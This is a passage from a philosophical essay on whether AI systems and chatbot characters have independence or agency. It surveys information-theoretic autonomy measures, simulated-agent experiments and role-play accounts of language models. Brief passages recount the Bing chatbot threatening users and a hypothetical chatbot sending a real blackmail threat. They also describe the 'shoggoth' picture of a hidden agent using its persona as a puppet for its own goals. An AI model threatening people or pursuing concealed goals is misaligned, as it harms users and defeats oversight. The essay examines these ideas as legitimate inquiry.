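The argument depends mostly on the ability to achieve arbitrary goals. A vacuum cleaner with an internal timer seems to satisfy the definition of autonomy, but it cannot run every possible program. Real machines and people also have finite memories, whereas strict undecidability requires unlimited storage. Azadi acknowledges that his framework often assumes unbounded resources.

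Even if one accepts every stage, the argument shows only that autonomy leads to unpredictability, not that unpredictability leads to autonomy. Azadi nevertheless concludes that unpredictability is part of what makes a system truly autonomous, which would not follow from the theorem. Similarly, all whales are mammals, but it doesn't follow that being a mammal is what makes something a whale.

A very simple cellular automaton called Rule 110, which Azadi himself gives as an example of irreducibility, shows why this matters. It consists of a single row of cells, each on or off, and has these rules:

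- A cell that is on turns off if both its neighbours are on, and otherwise stays on.
- A cell that is off turns on if the neighbour to its right is on, and otherwise stays off.

Under Rule 110, the pattern from a single on cell grows leftwards, with 1 for on and 0 for off: 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that Rule 110 can carry out any computation from suitable starting rows. Some questions about its future are therefore undecidable.

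Rule 110 is still not an agent. Its rules do not divide the row into a system and its surroundings, and it has no goals. It also fails Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would adapt, because it would behave the same way whatever the consequences. With a great deal of work, someone could set up a starting row that makes Rule 110 run the program of a delivery robot in a simulated town. If that robot were an agent, its agency would come from how the program organised its behaviour. Another starting row might be equally hard to predict but compute nothing of interest.

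Azadi could point out that Rule 110 does not satisfy his definition of autonomy, since it has no environment to read from or write to. This is true and protects his theorem, but it also means that the other parts of his definition, not computational irreducibility, must distinguish an autonomous system from Rule 110. He also denies that any AI system can have genuine agency, citing Jaeger, but this too is an addition to the theorem, which places no limit on what an autonomous system is made of.

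An act does not have to be unpredictable to be someone's own. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink in restaurants. His friends can predict this because they know his reasons, but he still makes the choice. Azadi could reply that some other question about List's future might be undecidable, but that would not help explain why the order was his. A machine that reliably does what it has good reason to do should not count as less independent than one that does the same things erratically.

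### Not yet, not briefly, or not at all

Someone who says that nobody can reduce independence to a process may mean any of these claims:

- Nobody has yet specified the process.
- No short specification of the process exists.
- No specification of the process is possible.

The failure of existing definitions and the difficulty of explaining a complicated AI system without mentioning its goals support only the claim that nobody has specified the process yet. Broad's experience with silver chloride is a reason not to conclude more than this from what scientists cannot currently explain.

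Multiple realisability partly supports the claim that independence has no short specification, at least in physical terms. A list of every arrangement of cells or circuits that could make a system independent would be very long and perhaps endless. But a short functional specification might still cover them all, just as a description of what a gene does covers anything that could do it. Kim's account of reduction relies on this possibility.

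Computational irreducibility does not support the same claim, because it concerns how hard it is to predict what a system will do. Rule 110 can be stated in two sentences, but there is no short way to derive what it will eventually produce. Likewise, the process responsible for independence could be easy to write down even if nobody could foresee what a system running it would do.

A property can be undecidable and still be specified exactly. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Yet "it eventually stops" is an exact specification. If independence were undecidable in the same way, there would be no universal test for it, but engineers might still know what it was and prove that particular machines had it.

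Only the argument from strong emergence, among those considered here, could show that independence cannot be specified, and only in a limited sense. If a trans-ordinal law connected certain circuits with independence, describing the circuits would not describe independence itself. But the law would still specify which circuits were needed, so an engineer who somehow knew the law could build an independent machine without being able to deduce why it was independent.

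## Mathematical measures and their trial on simulated agents

If independence is a process, we should be able to measure how much of it a machine has. Most attempts compare how well a system's past and its surroundings each predict what it does next. However complicated a machine was, it would score zero if its surroundings determined its every state.

### Uncertainty in bits

Many of these measures are built from entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced into communication theory in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty. If a system can be in several states with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014, *The Information Theory of Individuality*), a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0.

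Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Conditional mutual information is the reduction for someone who already knows a third thing. Suppose two neighbours decide whether to carry umbrellas by listening to the same forecast. You can learn a good deal about whether one has an umbrella by seeing whether the other does. If you have already heard the forecast, you learn nothing more from seeing the other neighbour, so the conditional mutual information is 0.

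Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed conditional mutual information as a tentative measure of autonomy. Their measure is how much a system's present state tells us about its next state once we know the history of its surroundings:

*A* = *H*(next state | surroundings) − *H*(next state | surroundings and present state)

The vertical bar means "given", so the measure is the uncertainty left after watching only the surroundings, minus the uncertainty left after also looking at the system.

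### Machines with one bit

The simplest examples are devices that show either 0 or 1 at each step:

- A copier shows whatever its input was a moment ago. Anyone who knows the input already knows what it will show, so *A* = 0 − 0 = 0.
- A device that tosses a fair coin at every step is just as uncertain whether or not one knows its last result, so *A* = 1 − 1 = 0.
- A free-running clock alternates between 0 and 1, and an observer who has not looked at it does not know which it is showing. The surroundings leave 1 bit of uncertainty and a glance at the clock removes it, so *A* = 1 − 0 = 1.

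The measure thus doesn't give a system a higher score for being determined by its surroundings or for being unpredictable. This is an advantage over accounts that base independence on computational irreducibility, since a die and a clock get different scores. But an alternating clock gets a positive score and nobody thinks it is an agent, so a positive score is at most one of several things an agent needs.

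### Recordings and makers

Suppose a player loops a recording of a woman answering yes, yes, yes and no. It starts at a random point, and questions don't affect it. Its state is its position in the recording. Knowing the questions doesn't help identify the position, so all four positions are equally likely and the uncertainty is 2 bits. The present position determines the next one, so the player scores 2 bits, twice as much as the clock.

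An observer who notes only the answers, not the positions, gets a much lower score of about 0.12 bits, because either answer can follow a yes. The score is above 0 in both cases, even though every answer is the woman's. The player is independent of the people who question it, but this doesn't make it independent of the person it represents.

Counting the woman as part of the surroundings does not fix this. Her four recorded answers stay the same as the player moves through them, so knowing them does not reveal its position. Observed frequencies can reveal dependence on something only if that thing varies. Suppose instead that a factory makes thousands of players, each of which only ever repeats one answer, and that half hold one woman's yes and half another woman's no. A player picked at random scores 1 bit if only the questions count as surroundings, but 0 if the surroundings also include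 what the recorded woman said.

A maker's choices can also count as part of a machine's surroundings. If the clock's maker chose whether it would start at 0 or 1, and that choice is included, an observer can work out every later state by counting steps, so the clock's score falls from 1 bit to 0. The score of any deterministic machine also falls to 0 when its maker's choice of program and starting state is included, because these choices and the inputs since then determine what it does next.

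Krakauer and colleagues prove that extending a system's boundary to include more of its surroundings can raise its score but can't lower it. Moving the maker's settings from the machine to its surroundings therefore never raises the score.

If a machine's surroundings include everything its maker chose, the machine can score above 0 only if something random happens inside it and leaves a trace. A device that tosses a coin when someone switches it on, and displays the result from then on, would score 1 bit. This requirement is a strange basis for agency, and it is too strict for people if the universe is deterministic. Ernie, the man whom a goddess designed as a zygote, would then score 0 if his surroundings included her choices and the rest of the world. Anyone else would score 0 if their surroundings included the state of the world before their birth.

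### Influence in both directions

Bertschinger and colleagues say that their measure works well when the system cannot influence its surroundings, but chatbots influence their users. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to invent a dog, and it picks the name Biscuit at random from four names and keeps using it. The user's request leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the name, and the chatbot's earlier text removes them. But if the user then asks how old Biscuit is, the name becomes part of the history of the surroundings, and its contribution to the score drops to 0. The measure counts the chatbot's next use of the name as explained by the user's message, even though the user got the name from the chatbot.

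For a system with full control over its surroundings, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the surroundings and using the mutual information between the system's successive states, which they call *A*\*. This would give Biscuit credit again, but it also gives credit to a copier whose input happens to alternate. The copier's state then alternates too, so its present state perfectly predicts its next one and *A*\* is 1 bit, even though the copier does nothing except copy its input.

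Another approach is to measure how much knowing the surroundings improves a prediction made from the system's own state. If it adds nothing, the system is informationally closed. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a system can be closed without being causally independent, as long as the influence of the surroundings can be predicted from within the system. The copier with an alternating input is closed because one can predict from its current state what its input will make it show next. The difference *A*\* − *A*, called non-trivial informational closure, is supposed to indicate how far a system has information about its surroundings while remaining closed to them. The copier also scores 1 bit on this measure.

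A bedside lamp has the opposite problem. Its button switches it between on and off, and someone tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to press it. Neither the lamp's current state nor the button alone predicts the next state, but together they determine it, so *A* is 1 bit and *A*\* is 0. Bertschinger and colleagues call such interactions synergetic and accept that they remain a problem, because one cannot attribute the result to the system or to the surroundings alone.

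| Device | *A* (own state, given surroundings) | *A*\* (own state alone) | Information flowing in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier, random input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copier, alternating input | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free-running clock | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp, random presses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player with four recorded answers | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All these scores are in bits. The recording has the highest autonomy on either measure and is also perfectly closed.

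In *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands call a system self-determining if it influences its own future state more than the environment does. Unlike the other measures, this one has a threshold, but the player passes it easily.

### Prediction from noisy data

The neuroscientist Anil Seth devised a version called G-autonomy for quantities that vary continuously, such as speeds or populations. It uses Granger causality, which counts one variable as a cause of another if the first variable's past helps to predict the second. A researcher uses a linear equation to predict a variable from the past of its surroundings, then repeats the prediction with the variable's own past included. The score is the natural logarithm of the first prediction's error variance divided by the second's. If including the variable's own past cuts the error variance from 4 to 1, for example,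 the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it makes no difference, the score is ln 1, or 0.

G-autonomy is closely related to *A*, the measure in bits. Barnett, Barrett and Seth, in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, showed that the two ways of measuring influence are equivalent for variables with a bell-shaped distribution, but they can differ for other variables. The bedside lamp scores 1 bit on *A* but 0 on G-autonomy, because no linear equation captures a button that does opposite things in different states.

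Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, tested the measure on a simulation of predation and found that evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy. This fits the common idea that better adapted animals are less controlled by their surroundings. But it is not strong evidence that the measure tracks agency, because inertia can also produce a high score. A loaded lorry's speed a second ago helps predict its speed now, partly because it reflects hills and wind that the observer may not have recorded. Omitting such outside influences can make a system look more autonomous than it is.

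### Observing and intervening

Unlike the scores so far, which depend on what a system and its surroundings happen to do, interventional measures depend on what the system would do if someone set it to a chosen state. If an experimenter breaks the pattern of the alternating input, the copier follows the new signal, which shows that it was never running by itself. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a "causal" version of their measure for cases where one knows how the system and its surroundings interact.

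Interventions can also reveal abilities that a system has not used. For example, some smoke alarms, once triggered, sound until someone resets them. In a house that has never had a fire, such an alarm has always been silent. Its observed entropy is 0, so every measure based on observed states gives 0. If an engineer instead sets it to silent or sounding equally often, with no smoke present, it stays as she set it, so its present state provides 1 bit about its next state.

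Effective information generalises this experiment. The experimenter sets the whole system to each of its possible states with equal probability and measures how much those states constrain what comes next. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, object that for many systems with continuous states it is impossible to give every state equal probability. They also report the criticism that equal probabilities are unphysical and do not reflect actual causation. One could reply that testing a machine in unusual states is a normal way to find out how it works, but the score may then depend heavily on states the machine would never reach.

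Effective information does not show whether a system is one thing. Two unconnected clocks have 2 bits of it in total. So do two units that each copy the other, because every joint state leads to exactly one next state. This affects Krakauer and colleagues' suggestion to find an individual's boundary by adding parts until doing so no longer improves the prediction of its future, because adding an unrelated clock always raises the total by 1 bit.

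**Integrated information**, written Φ, is meant to distinguish these cases. It comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, but calculating it does not require accepting the theory's claims about experience. Roughly, Φ measures how much of a system's causal influence on itself is lost when the system is divided in the way that makes the least difference. Separating the two clocks loses nothing, so Φ is 0 for the pair, whereas separating the two copying units removes all the influence each has on the other. Φ is always 0 for a feed-forward system, in which signals pass from input to output without returning.

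None of these quantities shows whether a system's inner workings affect what it does. A toy car might contain an elaborate set of interacting units that aren't connected to its wheels. **The internal share of an act's causes** measures this effect by identifying which earlier states actually caused a movement and dividing the credit between sensors and internal units. The division uses Shapley values, a game theory method that averages what each contributor adds across every possible order of joining. If a robot turns only when a sensor and a memory unit are both on, each gets half the credit.

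A copier whose output comes straight from a sensor has an internal share of 0. But if the signal first passes through one internal unit, that unit is the direct cause of the output and the internal share becomes 1, even though the device still only copies its input, one step later. Researchers can trace the causes further back to the sensor, but then they have to decide how far to go. The recorded answers also come from inside the player, so its share is 1 unless researchers trace the answers back to the woman.

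### Ninety-seven small navigators

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) calculates these quantities, apart from G-autonomy, for the same set of simulated agents. Each agent was a small network of units that were either on or off, with up to five sensors, up to four hidden units between sensors and motors, and three motor units that could turn the agent or move it forwards or backwards. Simulated evolution determined the connections and each unit's logical rule, so networks with different structures could arise for the same task.

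The agents had to follow a path with 45-degree turns, where symbols showed whether to go left or right. They earned a point for each location they visited along the path and lost a quarter of a point for every step off it. Those that reached the goal early also earned points for the remaining time. There were three tasks:

- In the simplest, one symbol always meant left and the other always meant right.
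- In the next, there were the same two symbols, but their meanings changed at random between trials. An agent therefore had to find out what they meant and remember it, which is called associative memory.
- In the last, there were four symbols, again with random meanings.

Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each task, over 50,000 generations for the simplest and 150,000 for the others, and took one agent from the final generation of each run. All 50 agents in the simplest task completed every path, but only 31 did in the task with two changing symbols and 16 in the task with four. These 97 agents also completed two maps they had not evolved on, and the rest of the analysis covers only them.

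**The observed autonomy measure** treated the last four sets of sensor readings as the agent's surroundings. It hardly varied among agents evolved for the same task, and was close to 0 bits in the simplest task and about 1 bit in the other two. Albantakis thinks the bit in the two-symbol task is probably the agent's memory of which symbol means left. In the four-symbol task, none of the successful agents used both of the sensors needed to tell all four symbols apart, and two used neither, which may explain why the value was no higher than in the two-symbol task.

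The agents were deterministic, so this bit would presumably disappear if one included enough earlier sensor readings. The meaning of the symbols came from the surroundings. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger (2009) also reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. Albantakis argues that memory should count toward autonomy because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings. That seems right, since a woman who follows advice her grandmother gave her thirty years ago acts for herself, even though someone who knew everything she had ever heard might have predicted what she did.

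**The interventional version** of the measure was also higher in the tasks with changing symbols, but it varied widely among agents within each task. Its correlation with the observed version was 0.70, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly. The observed version therefore mostly reflected what the task required, while the interventional one also reflected how a particular network was built.

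**Integrated information** (Φ) was 0 for every network whose units had only feed-forward connections to one another. All 97 networks had at least one hidden unit that fed back into itself, so none was strictly feed-forward, but a unit's connection to itself is not enough to make Φ positive. Most of the successful agents in the simplest task had Φ = 0, and networks with zero Φ and networks with positive Φ both completed all the paths in all three tasks. Φ also did not correlate clearly with informational closure, although both are supposed to indicate how separate a system is from its surroundings.

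**The internal share of the causes** varied widely within each task and did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. In the simplest task, one agent had a high internal share even though its interventional autonomy was low and its integrated information was 0. Another had a low internal share and intermediate interventional autonomy.

The disagreement is unsurprising because the measures concern different things. Albantakis groups them under self-determination (how far a system determines its own internal states), closure (whether it forms a unit separate from its surroundings) and agency (how far its actions come from within). But the disagreement matters for anyone who hopes to identify independence with what one of these formulas measures, because the choice of formula would change which of two equally successful agents counted as more independent.

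### What the navigators can settle

Albantakis concludes that how a system does something matters for its autonomy, so two systems with equivalent behaviour may be autonomous to very different degrees. The experiment shows that different processes can produce similar success, but it supports this conclusion only if one already accepts that autonomy depends on causal structure. Someone who accepts multiple realisability could say instead that the successful agents were equally independent and had evolved that independence in different ways.

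The agents also may not have behaved alike. An agent could finish a path with changing symbols without associative memory by using another, slower strategy. Some of the variation in the internal share may therefore reflect differences in behaviour as well as in wiring.

A larger problem is that the comparison had no agreed cases to test the measures against. All 97 agents were of the same kind, and nobody knows independently of the measures which of them, if any, acted for themselves. The closest substitute would be to calculate the same scores for a network that plainly acts and one that only replays another network's recorded movements. The example of the simple player suggests that several of the scores would not distinguish the two.

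The agents were tiny, and their networks did not change during their lives. They did not learn, maintain themselves or choose new goals, so the results provide no evidence about organisational closure and little about systems that revise their own rules. The agents were also deterministic, so the results are a poor guide to chatbots that choose words partly at random.

### Agents that learn

Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, tried Bertschinger's measures on agents that learn from rewards. One agent, a neural network with a memory of 32 units, had to reproduce the repeating symbol pattern 2, 1, 1. At the start of each repetition, the experimenters hid the whole pattern with a set probability. They tested probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and trained the network from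 30 random starting points at each one.

When the pattern was mostly visible, the network could copy it, and its own previous state accounted for only a small part of what one could predict about its next state. That share rose almost steadily as the pattern became harder to see, and it made up most of the total when the pattern was mostly hidden and the network had to rely on memory.

This is good evidence that the measure can detect reliance on memory in a trained network. It also helped predict performance among agents trained with a mostly hidden pattern. Those whose own state contributed more unique information tended to do better when the experimenters added errors to what the agents saw. But the agent had learned the pattern from its surroundings, and its makers had decided that it should reproduce that pattern. As with the player, a high score here means that the agent can keep reproducing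 something without looking at it.

In the other experiment, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid collecting food from the corners. Its autonomy scores fell towards the end of training, which Ingel and colleagues attribute to optimal behaviour being restrictive. When food rarely disappeared, the best policy was always to go after it, and the agent's state then contributed no unique information. A person who always goes to the nearest food shop might score 0 for the same reason, even though she would still be acting each time she went.

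In the grid experiment, the researchers also had to choose how to define the agent's state. Using its location gave results that were hard to interpret, so they used the corners it was heading for. This choice is sensible, but it builds a description of the agent's aims into the calculation. Anyone using the measure to establish whether the agent has aims would therefore be assuming part of the answer.

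Ingel and colleagues went further than Bertschinger by dividing the information into parts that are unique to the agent's state, shared with the surroundings, or synergistic, meaning available only from both together. *A* adds the unique and synergistic parts, and *A*\* adds the unique and shared parts. They suggest that the unique part is often closest to what people mean by autonomy. Counting only that part would remove the bedside lamp's one bit of autonomy, which seems an improvement, but the free-running clock would keep its bit. Researchers also have not agreed on a single formula for dividing the information.

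### Independence from one's own parts

Barnett and Seth use "independence" in another sense. They call a large-scale variable dynamically independent if knowing the small-scale details does not improve predictions of it beyond what its own past already allows. If *X* is the detailed system and *Y* the large-scale variable, the degree of dependence is

*T* = *H*(next *Y* | past *Y*) − *H*(next *Y* | past *Y* and past *X*)

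and *Y* is dynamically independent when *T* is 0. If the system has surroundings, one adds their history to both terms.

Barnett and Seth give the example of a galaxy, whose future total momentum can be predicted with Newton's laws from its present total momentum alone, without knowing where any star is. Most other summaries of the stars lack this property. They developed a method for finding variables that have it, and tried it on an artificial system of nine interacting variables. The method found one perfectly independent summary with two dimensions and another with six, but none with five. Barnett and Seth treat the results across all scales as a portrait of the system's emergent structure.

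This gives a precise meaning to the idea that a higher-level description can work without the details. For instance, an engineer might find that a robot's plan and surroundings predict its next plan as well as a complete record of its circuits does. This result would support List's claim that aims can explain behaviour better than detailed physical states do, but it would not show that the plan was irreducible. The full history of a system's parts and surroundings already contains any information that a summary of those parts provides about the summary's own future, and Barnett and Seth say explicitly that the large-scale process reduces to its small-scale causes.

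They also say that dynamical independence is not autonomy, because a completely random variable can have it. Suppose one of a system's variables is a fresh coin toss at every step. Nothing in the rest of the system helps to predict the next toss, so *T* is 0, but the variable's own past doesn't help either. *Software in the natural world* (2024), which builds on the same framework, also warns that noise can be dynamically independent without any underlying causal structure. G-autonomy, by contrast, requires a variable's past to help predict it. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, had already distinguished this "self-causation" from independence of microscopic detail.

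The galaxy passes even though its momentum is highly predictable, and it is no more an agent than the coin is. A system's independence from its own parts is therefore different from its independence from its surroundings, its operator, its maker or the person it represents. We might be able to predict a puppet's overall posture without knowing the details of its joints, but that would not make the puppet independent of the puppeteer.

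### Larger systems

The interventional measures are hard to apply to anything like a modern language model because it has so many possible states. A computer can go through all 4,096 joint states of twelve on-off units, but three hundred units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to go through. Researchers can use samples or simplified descriptions instead, but the result then depends partly on the simplification. They are still working on better ways to estimate such measures. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026), for example, deals with a related measure of how well large-scale features predict a system's future.

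Recent work on language models has used similar mathematics for other purposes. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures how much an agent's actions influence its environment. The method converts text describing observations and actions into lists of numbers and estimates the mutual information from those. It can handle long tasks that a calculation over every state could not. However, an agent can have influence or independence without the other. A remote-controlled digger can transform a building site while its operator decides every movement, and a prisoner who refuses to speak makes her own decision but has little influence on her cell. *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models* (Cukier, 2026) applies conditional mutual information to the variety of answers a model gives to a query, and does not offer it as a measure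 of autonomy.

Some results for a chatbot follow from the definitions alone. If it always chooses the most probable next word, its weights, its instructions and the user's messages determine its replies, so its score is 0 when all of these count as surroundings. If it chooses words at random and its earlier choices affect later ones, as with the name of the dog, it can score above 0, at least until the user repeats those choices. But if an operator chose the seed, the number used to start generating the random numbers, and that choice also counts as part of the surroundings, the score returns to 0 even though the chatbot writes the same words.

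## Characters played by language models: agents or depictions

The information measures treat a chatbot as one system, but its users talk to a character, the person-like figure that a language model plays in a conversation. One model can play a pirate for one user and a tax adviser for another at the same time. The pirate might be an agent even if the model is not. Or the pirate might be a role that the model performs, as an actor performs Napoleon. Perhaps neither the pirate nor the model is an agent.

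### How one model comes to play many characters

A language model takes a sequence of words and assigns a probability, *P*(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ), to each word that could come next. A program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large collection that includes novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews. A model that predicts such text well can continue a quarrel as an angry person would, or a sermon as a preacher would.

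*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how this produces a chatbot. The developer places hidden text before the conversation, describing a helpful assistant and giving a few sample exchanges. The most likely continuation of the user's message is then what such an assistant would say, so the model plays that part. As the conversation grows, it can outweigh the hidden text and change the part. In February 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine threatened some users and told others that it loved them. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the model was playing a character, not exposing real feelings. The rejected lover is a stock figure in fiction, and a conversation can make that figure's words the most likely continuation.

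Their account focused on models that had received only this initial training. Companies now train their chatbots much further. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that the initial training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users normally talk to.

A language model need not settle on a character before it speaks, as an actor does before going on stage. At each point many characters fit the conversation so far, some more probably than others, and each new word narrows the range. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object, which is not alive and is bigger than a cat. When the player gives up, the chatbot says it was a piano, but if the player has it generate that reply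 again, it may say it was a lorry. A person who had thought of a piano would say "piano" both times, whereas the chatbot had only kept its answers consistent with one another. Developers can easily prevent this by having the model write an object down in hidden notes at the start, so such systems need not always lack this commitment.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the underlying model has no agency, beliefs or goals of its own, and that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". In their view, the chatbot can play a character who acts for himself, but nothing behind the character does so. They admit that the difference between playing such an agent and being one looks "a little moot" once the chatbot can send emails.

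This is a bigger problem for Shanahan and colleagues than they suggest. If an actor playing Hamlet really stabs a colleague, we blame the actor, since Hamlet does not exist. If a chatbot playing a blackmailer sends a real threat, and there is no actor behind the part, then either the character sent it or no agent in the machine did. People may be responsible in either case. Shanahan and colleagues need to show that no agent in the machine sent the threat, but their account of how the words arise does not by itself rule out that the character did.

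### Whether the same companion is there throughout

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the lasting companion in a chat is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, set out his argument in order to answer it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Every reply in a conversation is a separate processing event.
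2. A data centre in Vancouver might handle one reply, one in Virginia the next and one in Texas the one after that.
3. Many models also consist of numerous sub-networks, only some of which deal with any given input.
4. So there is usually no single running copy of the model that handles the whole conversation, and only the written record passes from one step to the next.
5. A written record is not enough to make the speaker at one step the same as the speaker at another.

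Birch denies that a series of processing steps adds up to one companion with a continuing mental life. Similarly, a doctor who takes over a patient and reads her predecessor's notes does not become her predecessor. Birch does allow that there could in principle be momentary mental states within a single step.

Keeling and Street interpret continuity as the philosopher Derek Parfit did. Two mental states are connected if the earlier one helps cause the later one in a suitable way, as when someone remembers an experience or carries out an intention. A person today is continuous with a child of fifty years ago if overlapping chains of these connections link them, even if she has forgotten most of her childhood.

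On this interpretation, the comparison with doctors is poor, because the new doctor has her own memories and habits, while the copies of a model in Virginia and Texas are functional duplicates. A second doctor with exactly the first doctor's memories and dispositions would presumably be psychologically continuous with her. Birch could respond that companies sometimes send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, and the two models are not duplicates. Characters would then last through some conversations and not others, which Keeling and Street admit would favour neither side.

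Their main reply to Birch is that characters exist in the conversation, where user and model each keep predicting what the other will do, and not inside any one model. Suppose a user tells the Assistant off for being condescending, and it apologises profusely when it lapses again an hour later. The earlier exchange helped shape the later one in the way continuity requires. Any model that can represent the character and carry on in the same manner will preserve that continuity, wherever it runs.

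Keeling and Street compare such a character with the Dread Pirate Roberts in the novel *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on in turn. The example could equally support Birch, since sailors who believe that one man has been robbing ships for decades are wrong. Keeling and Street avoid this by supposing, for the sake of illustration, that Roberts has a mind distinct from those of the men who play him. But Birch's opponents have to show that a played character can have such a mind. The reply therefore establishes that a lasting character is compatible with scattered processing, as one would expect from multiple realisability, but not that such a character exists.

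### Dungeons and Dragons

To argue that there is one, Keeling and Street begin with characters that seem to have minds but don't. In their example, Roberta and Callum play Dungeons and Dragons, a game in which people act out characters in an imaginary world. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who is intolerant and snaps at bards. Callum plays Cadenza the Bard, who follows the Queen everywhere and answers every question with a rambling treatise on the meaning of life.

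Callum predicts the Queen very well by assuming that she wants order at court and despises bards, but he cannot predict her by studying Roberta's neurons. If having a mind just means showing what Dennett calls a real pattern of beliefs and desires, the Queen appears to have a mind.

A better explanation of the game is that Roberta wants to keep the pretence going and enjoy herself, and has beliefs about how the Queen behaves. We can predict whatever the Queen does from these facts about Roberta, so we need only the minds of the two players, not four minds. We can also predict things that we could not predict from the Queen's psychology. For example, if Cadenza began to discuss the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, Roberta might stop playing and talk to Callum about the rules.

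Reducing four minds to two simplifies the explanation less than it seems to, because Roberta's beliefs about the Queen have to include every trait that the predictions rely on. During uninterrupted play, the explanation with fewer minds may therefore be no shorter. The interruptions are better evidence because they show that the Queen's behaviour depends on Roberta's aims in situations where the Queen's own aims are irrelevant.

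The case implies the criterion that a figure is only a representation when its acts are better explained by whoever plays it than by the figure's own psychology. This gives the right answer for a puppet, since the puppeteer's intentions explain the performance and any interruptions to it. It also explains why an actor playing a king isn't giving orders. Unlike most definitions of agency, the criterion compares two explanations instead of naming a process. To apply it to a chatbot, however, someone must still identify the player, which is difficult.

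### The user, the model and the character

Keeling and Street consider two possible players in a conversation with a chatbot. One is the user, who might be keeping up a pretence with herself. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man named Chuck befriends a volleyball with a painted face and calls it Wilson. Wilson does nothing unless something pushes it. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and each separately predicted Wilson's moods, they would have no reason to agree, and nothing the ball did could show that either was wrong.

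Unlike Wilson, a chatbot's character answers back. Two users can each guess whether it will refuse a request, make the request and revise their opinions in the same direction. The character therefore shows a pattern that observers can check, which Wilson does not, and Keeling and Street are surely right that such users are not inventing everything. But the detective in a film also shows such a pattern, so having one does not distinguish an agent from a good depiction.

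The other possible player is the model. If it plays the Assistant as Roberta plays the Queen, the Assistant has no mind of its own. Some people picture language models this way, as shoggoths, shapeless alien creatures that hold up a friendly mask. *The Persona Selection Model* places this picture on a spectrum of views about what lies behind the Assistant. In the extreme version of the picture, an outer agent uses the Assistant as a puppet to pursue its own goals.

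Keeling and Street argue against the model as player on the ground that several copies of a model, or several different models, may produce one character, so no single mind is behind it. But this is hard to reconcile with their answer to Birch. If the Assistant can survive a move from Virginia to Texas because the two copies have the same dispositions and the same transcript, then somebody playing the Assistant could survive it too. A defender might reply that the character exists in the conversation, whereas a player would have to exist in a model. But on Keeling and Street's account, the character's psychology consists of the transcript and the model's dispositions to continue it, and a player could consist of those too.

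Their other reason is empirical. Drawing on Marks and colleagues, they say that outside conversations with users, models that have had the later training behave much like models that have not. Both may produce structured data files, for example, and psychology does not help explain this. They conclude that the model is best understood through what it is designed to do, which is to predict text, and that it is simpler to credit the character with a mind. The similarity is some evidence against a scheming creature present in everything the model does. It is weaker evidence against a player who appears only when there is a part to play, because such a player might not show in tasks like producing data files.

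The game of twenty questions raises a different difficulty. A character who had thought of a piano would not change it to a lorry, but a program drawing words from a set of probabilities might well do so. We can then predict the conversation better from the program's mechanism than from the character's supposed memory, even if the character has no player. The criterion should therefore cover whatever produces a figure's behaviour as well as whoever plays it. Films need the same extension, since nobody is performing when the projector runs.

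Keeling and Street accept something close to this for thin characters. If a user types "You are a pirate" and the model responds with pirate clichés, the instruction and the model's text prediction explain the result well enough. They credit only richer characters with minds, and only during conversations that elicit those characters. They do not claim such characters are conscious. Their conclusion also depends on the view that having beliefs and desires is just being usefully predictable in terms of them.

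If they are right, the character's independence would not be a process in the model, because the character would exist partly in what the user does. Some of the character's acts could still be its own, just as each person in a conversation makes her own remarks even though the conversation needs both. But an engineer with complete access to the model but none to the conversation would be unable to find the character.

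### Taking the persona away

An actor usually leaves traces in every role. Keeling and Street mention that the Queen might share the sense of humour of Roberta, who plays her. If a model is more than a neutral stage for characters, its own tendencies should similarly show up in very different characters.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, looked for such tendencies in 40 stories, half of them English short stories and half scripts for short Chinese dramas. They stopped each story about 50 to 70 percent of the way through and gave every main character a persona, a written profile of that character's traits, relationships, private knowledge and goals. One language model then played all the main characters, with nothing directing the plot. The researchers repeated this with six models from different companies.

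Whenever a character made a choice with consequences, the researchers reran the moment without the persona, keeping only the character's name, location, factual memories and the story so far. A separate judge model labelled both actions on a scale of how hard the character pushed: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line by means such as force, threats or theft. The judge also read the persona and the situation, with the actual choice hidden, and decided which labels the persona supported.

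Zhang and colleagues think of each choice as the result of two factors:

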